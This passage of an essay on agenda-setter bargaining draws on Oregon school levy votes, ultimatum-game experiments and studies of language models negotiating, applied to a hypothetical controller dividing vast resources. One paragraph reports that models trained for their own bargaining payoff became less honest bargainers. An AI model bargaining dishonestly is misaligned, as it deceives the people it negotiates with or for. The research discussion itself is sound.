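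Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, estimated how much this warning increased the budgets that school boards proposed. They used 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971, and allowed for differences in income, each household's share of the tax, and the number of students per family. The average first proposal was $957 per student. They estimated that voters treated any default below about $211 per student as too low to run the schools. Districts just below this threshold proposed budgets 14.3% larger than similar districts just above it. The estimate is imprecise, and anything from about 4% to 25% would fit the data.

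This supports Romer and Rosenthal's model, but the effect is much smaller than in its simplest version, where a default of zero lets the board pass twice what the median voter wants. Above the threshold, a district with a 10% higher default proposed about 2% more spending, while the simplest version predicts less. Once the default reached roughly $430 per student, proposals were as large as in districts that couldn't have opened at all. Perhaps the places that cared most about schools had already voted themselves larger tax bases. Romer and Rosenthal had also shown that a board unsure of who will turn out to vote might propose either more or less when the default is higher. Whatever the explanation, boards had power when voters faced closed schools, but little when voters faced only a somewhat smaller budget.

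The boards also gained because voters underestimated how much money schools would have under the default. State grants averaged $229 per student, which would have put nearly every district above the threshold if voters had counted the money. Ladha and colleagues found that voters acted as if almost none of it existed. A controller could gain in the same way by convincing the others that they would have 5 units without a deal when they would really have 20.

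In *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) studied Oregon school districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986. They found that large districts used low defaults and the implicit threat of closure to get more spending than the median voter wanted. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) covers 544 New York districts in the 1975–76 school year and finds that the large ones behaved more like Romer and Rosenthal's setter, while proposals in the small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted. Voters in a small town may find it easier to hold a school board to account.

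### The safety net

In May 1987, Oregonians amended the state constitution to stop the school closures. Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)* records 55.5% in favour. After that, a district whose levy failed could collect as much as it had the year before, and its board had to adjust the budget to keep the schools open.

Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used this change to test the model again in *The twilight of the setter?*. Before 1987 the default was often zero or very low, and from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. They found that this safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the default. This is better evidence than the 1971 comparison, because a new law changed the default for the whole state. Other things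 also changed in Oregon during the 1980s, including the economy, which had been in a long slump, so the law may not explain all of the difference.

Voters quickly used their new freedom to refuse levies. By September 1987, 37 of the state's 304 districts, with 15% of its public school students, were running on the safety net, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*. Hillsboro's voters refused a $2.5 million levy, and the district cut 50 teachers and all its sports. La Grande's voters refused a $500,000 levy, and the district cut band, choir, drama and buses for rural students. Critics called the law a "safety noose". Under the old default, refusing could have closed the schools in both towns, but now voters could choose a cheaper school system and keep the schools open.

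Oregon's voters could improve their own default because the state constitution ranks above every school board, and the boards obeyed it. Even so, it took them a long time, and earlier proposals to guarantee districts an annual levy had all failed at the polls.

### Refusing at a cost

Schools in Oregon closed nine times between 1976 and 1987 because voters refused to fund them. In Estacada, voters rejected a $2.9 million tax increase by 1,784 votes to 1,635 (Education Week, *Oregon County Closes Schools Indefinitely*, 1981). They had turned down four similar proposals within a year, and the superintendent shut the schools that Friday. In November 1985, the Sandy school board cut its request and warned that the schools would have to close if the levy failed. The levy would have raised the average homeowner's tax by $14, but it failed by 35 votes, and the schools closed three days later.

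These voters may not have given up much by refusing. About three quarters of the state's voters had no children in school, and four of Sandy's six lumber mills had shut down, so some families could hardly pay the tax they already owed. But people in Sandy also gave reasons that had little to do with money. Some resented the teachers' pay rise or disliked what the schools taught, and parents told the Los Angeles Times that voting against the levy was the only control they had.

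Voters gained little by refusing, because the board put the same levy to another vote a month later. Other boards behaved similarly in 1971. Voters rejected the first proposal in 42 of the 111 districts that Ladha and colleagues studied. Sixteen of those 42 boards made the same proposal again, and three asked for slightly more. The average proposal in these districts fell only from $985 per student to $973, yet all 42 passed a budget by the fourth vote. Turnout may explain why. In a Michigan district, an identical proposal passed on the second attempt because more women with school-age children voted. If the proposer can wait, a weak side that can refuse only for a while may do no better than one that accepts immediately.

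Economists have studied refusals under more controlled conditions since 1982, when Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining*. One student proposed how to divide a few German marks, and another could accept the offer or refuse it and leave both with nothing. Someone who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing. But the proposers offered about a third on average, and some responders refused low offers. In a much larger dataset described in *Information Bargaining* (2025), people accepted equal splits more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones, even when the players met only once.

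In a 2004 meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers, Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders refused 16% of offers. A proposer who keeps 60% and succeeds 84% of the time gets about half of the total on average. Proposers therefore do about as well as they would under Nash's equal split, even though the rules give them all the bargaining power.

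In the 100-unit example, a controller facing responders like these would average about 70 units, rather than the 80 predicted by the setter model. The table compares the two results for each of the three defaults used earlier.

| Defaults (controller, others) | Controller's units if the others accept anything as good as their default | Controller's average if the others behave like people in ultimatum games |
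|---|---|---|
| 60, 20 | 80 | about 70 |
| 55, 5 | 95 | about 75 |
| 0, 0 | 100 | about 50 |

The controller still gains by threatening to leave the others with 5 units, but the gain is 5 units instead of 15. Pushing both defaults to zero would be a bad mistake. These conclusions assume that people treat 20 units on top of unequal defaults the way they treat a fresh pot of money, which may be wrong. They also assume that refusals stay as common when much more is at stake.

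People are probably less likely to refuse a low offer when the stakes are very large. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in villages in northeast India with pots from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth many months' pay. Their instructions encouraged proposers to make low offers so that there would be enough to study. Responders refused the same percentage offer less often as the pot grew, and almost none refused at the highest stakes. In the 100-unit example, an offer of 5 units is a billion galaxies. If the Indian results carry over, a controller could offer very little and expect people to accept.

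But the villagers accepted because they could use the money. Someone with satiable wants could use very few of a billion galaxies, and so would lose little by turning them down in anger. High stakes may therefore make refusals rarer only among people who want more than they could ever use themselves.

People might not care much whether an offer comes from a machine or a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people how appropriate it would be to refuse various offers. They thought refusing a low offer from a language model was as appropriate as refusing one from a person. In both cases, they thought refusal became less appropriate as the offer rose from nothing towards 40%.

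### When both sides can make demands

Nash's theory does worse in laboratory tests than the outside-option principle, under which an option to leave matters only if it beats the deal on offer. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton tested this principle in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989). Pairs of people took turns proposing how to divide £7, and the pot shrank if they delayed. In some games, one of them could leave with £2 or £4. If the principle is right, that player should get £3.50 with the smaller option, the same as with no option, and £4 with the larger one. If people treat the option as a disagreement payoff and split the rest equally, the player should get £4.50 with the smaller option and £5.50 with the larger one.

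The bargains fitted the principle better. This favours the lower of the two splits worked out earlier, 60 units rather than 70, for a controller that can claim its 60 units only by walking out.

Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich varied the disagreement payoffs in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013). Both players knew the size of the pot and what each would get without a deal. In Nash's solution, raising one side's disagreement payoff by one unit raises its share by half a unit. In the experiment, shares moved in the predicted direction but by much less. This held whether players each made one simultaneous demand or negotiated freely, and also when the pot was four times as large. Risk aversion couldn't explain the weak response, but some concern for the other player's payoff could.

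Suppose the agreed split responded to the defaults half as strongly as in Nash's solution, so that the controller got 50 units plus a quarter of the gap between the defaults. With defaults of 60 and 20, it would get 60 units instead of 70. If it committed to a default that left the others with 5 units and itself with 55, its share would rise to 62.5, a gain of 2.5 instead of 5.

This kind of moderation can't do much when the defaults are very unequal. With defaults of 95 and 2, the same formula gives the controller about 73 units, which it would refuse because it gets 95 without a deal. It would accept 73 only if it cared enough about the others to give up part of its own default, which nobody needs to do in a laboratory game.

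Extra rounds of talks also seem to affect people differently than theory predicts. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) reports experiments at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine, in which groups voted on how to divide a sum. In theory, the first proposer had a very strong position. In one set of games, though, the first proposer's share fell significantly at both universities as the possible number of rounds rose. Being able to predict who would propose next should have strengthened the first proposer, but there was no sign that it did. No single setter makes every proposal in these games, so they don't directly test the result that a setter can take everything in three rounds. But that result requires voters to reason backwards from the last round, and the players apparently either didn't do this or expected others not to.

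### How language models bargain

AI systems might do much of the bargaining over space, on either side. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama with human players. As responders in the ultimatum game, all except DeepSeek would accept lower offers than people would. If the others in the 100-unit example sent one of these more accepting models to negotiate for them, the controller could offer less than it could if they negotiated themselves.

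Newer models differ in how often they accept offers. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) covers 2,700 simulated ultimatum games between models instructed to be greedy, fair or selfless. A later check, with 10 games for each condition, added two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three of the four accepted at least 80% of the time in nearly every condition. The fourth accepted as little as 30% of the time in some conditions where the proposer was told to be selfless. Proposers didn't always follow their instructions, and those told to be selfless often kept more than 30% for themselves.

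The ultimatum game is also a poor test of how a model would behave in an unfamiliar situation, because the model's training data probably includes many descriptions of the game. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced emotions in models before asking them to accept or refuse unfair splits, and it gives this exposure as a possible reason why the effects resembled those in people.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, used a more ordinary negotiation, over the price of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. When neither side had an advantage, people settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint. In the same condition, four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini), each negotiating against a copy of itself, settled at median prices from $225,000 to $228,500.

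Shah and colleagues tested whether the models used leverage by giving one side a better or worse alternative to the deal, and less or more time pressure. A strong seller or a weak buyer should raise the price, and a weak seller or a strong buyer should lower it. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the models also had details of the house and its neighbours.

| Who has the advantage or disadvantage | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
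|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

GPT-4.1-nano settled at the seller's best price in all four cases, and GPT-4o-mini settled at the buyer's. With o4-mini, sellers did much better when they were weak than when they were strong. GPT-4.1-mini gave strong buyers a better price than weak ones, but its sellers got the same price either way. People underreact to defaults, while these models mostly ignored them. All four are small models, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Shah and colleagues compared the models with people only when neither side had an advantage, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have handled these cases.

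A model's instructions may affect its share of a deal more than its situation does. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but took almost three rounds on average, while ideal bargainers would need 1.25. The delay used up between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. The strongest influence on the split was how patient the agent was instructed to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation the study could explain. In Rubinstein's model, a more patient side gets a larger share because delay actually hurts it less. Here, a firm can instruct its agent to be patient however much delay actually hurts the firm, although no one setting was best for every role and model.

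Developers can also train a model to bargain harder. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training models for their own bargaining payoff made them stronger and less honest bargainers. When both the buyer and the seller had this training, the seller came out ahead instead of the two settling on the midpoint, and together they did worse than the untrained models. Honest bargaining in today's models is therefore weak evidence that a model would bargain honestly after a controller had trained it to win.

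A proposer can also fail by asking for too much. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups. One copy chose a single offer from four plans, and if any of the three voted no, each group got its default. In one game the defaults were 41, 42 and 42 points, and the proposer represented the first group. The second group's representative asked for a plan that gave the groups 51, 58 and 60. The proposer offered one that gave them 77, 33 and 71, the second group refused, and everyone got the default. Another plan would have given them 57, 47 and 50, which was better than the default for every group and better for the proposer than the plan the second group had asked for.

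Proposers often offered plans that would have hurt one group. Only six of 60 games produced a deal that benefited everyone, while picking plans at random would have put such a deal to a vote about half the time. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of such deals rose to 31. Across both versions, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone and blocked all 83 that would have hurt one group. Ali chose this model partly because it had voted reliably in its own interest in a screening test, so the vetoes were fairly likely. The proposers' errors are more surprising, because the proposers could see every group's payoffs and knew they needed all three votes.

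If a controller relied on an AI like this in the 100-unit example, it might offer the others 10 units, be refused, and end up with 60 units instead of 80. The others would get 20 units either way. Better models would presumably make this mistake less often, and the others would then lose anything they might have gained from a proposer's incompetence.

### Proposers who don't need everyone's consent

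In most of these experiments, and in Oregon, the proposer got nothing new unless the other side agreed. Ali also ran games with GPT-4.1 in which the proposer needed either two votes out of three or all three. In the 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and each left some group below its default. Requiring all three votes would have blocked all 15. Under unanimity, only two of 24 offers passed, and both helped everyone. Twelve games with one model are not much evidence, but the results match what the theory predicts when a proposer can leave out anyone whose vote it doesn't need.

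In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other cannot refuse. People still give something, but less than they offer in ultimatum games, which suggests that part of the generosity in those games comes from fear of refusal. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in the 2025 comparison. In the 2026 study of norms, people thought it was clearly inappropriate to give nothing.

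Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the hope that a controller would share because it would lose little by doing so, though not very close. The players divide a few dollars that an experimenter has handed them, and a language model that gives money away in a simulated game loses nothing. Nobody has competed for years to win the money or built a company around keeping it. Large gifts in a game like this might come from the same habits that would make a controller generous, or they might only reflect how little the players lose by being polite.

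In the experiments, anyone who refuses an offer also gets the default, because the experimenter pays it out exactly as promised. Similarly, an Oregon court could have stopped a school board from collecting a tax that voters had rejected. In the 100-unit example, the others can turn down a bad offer because they expect to keep their 20 units. If the controller could take those too, refusals like those in the experiments would give it no reason to offer more.
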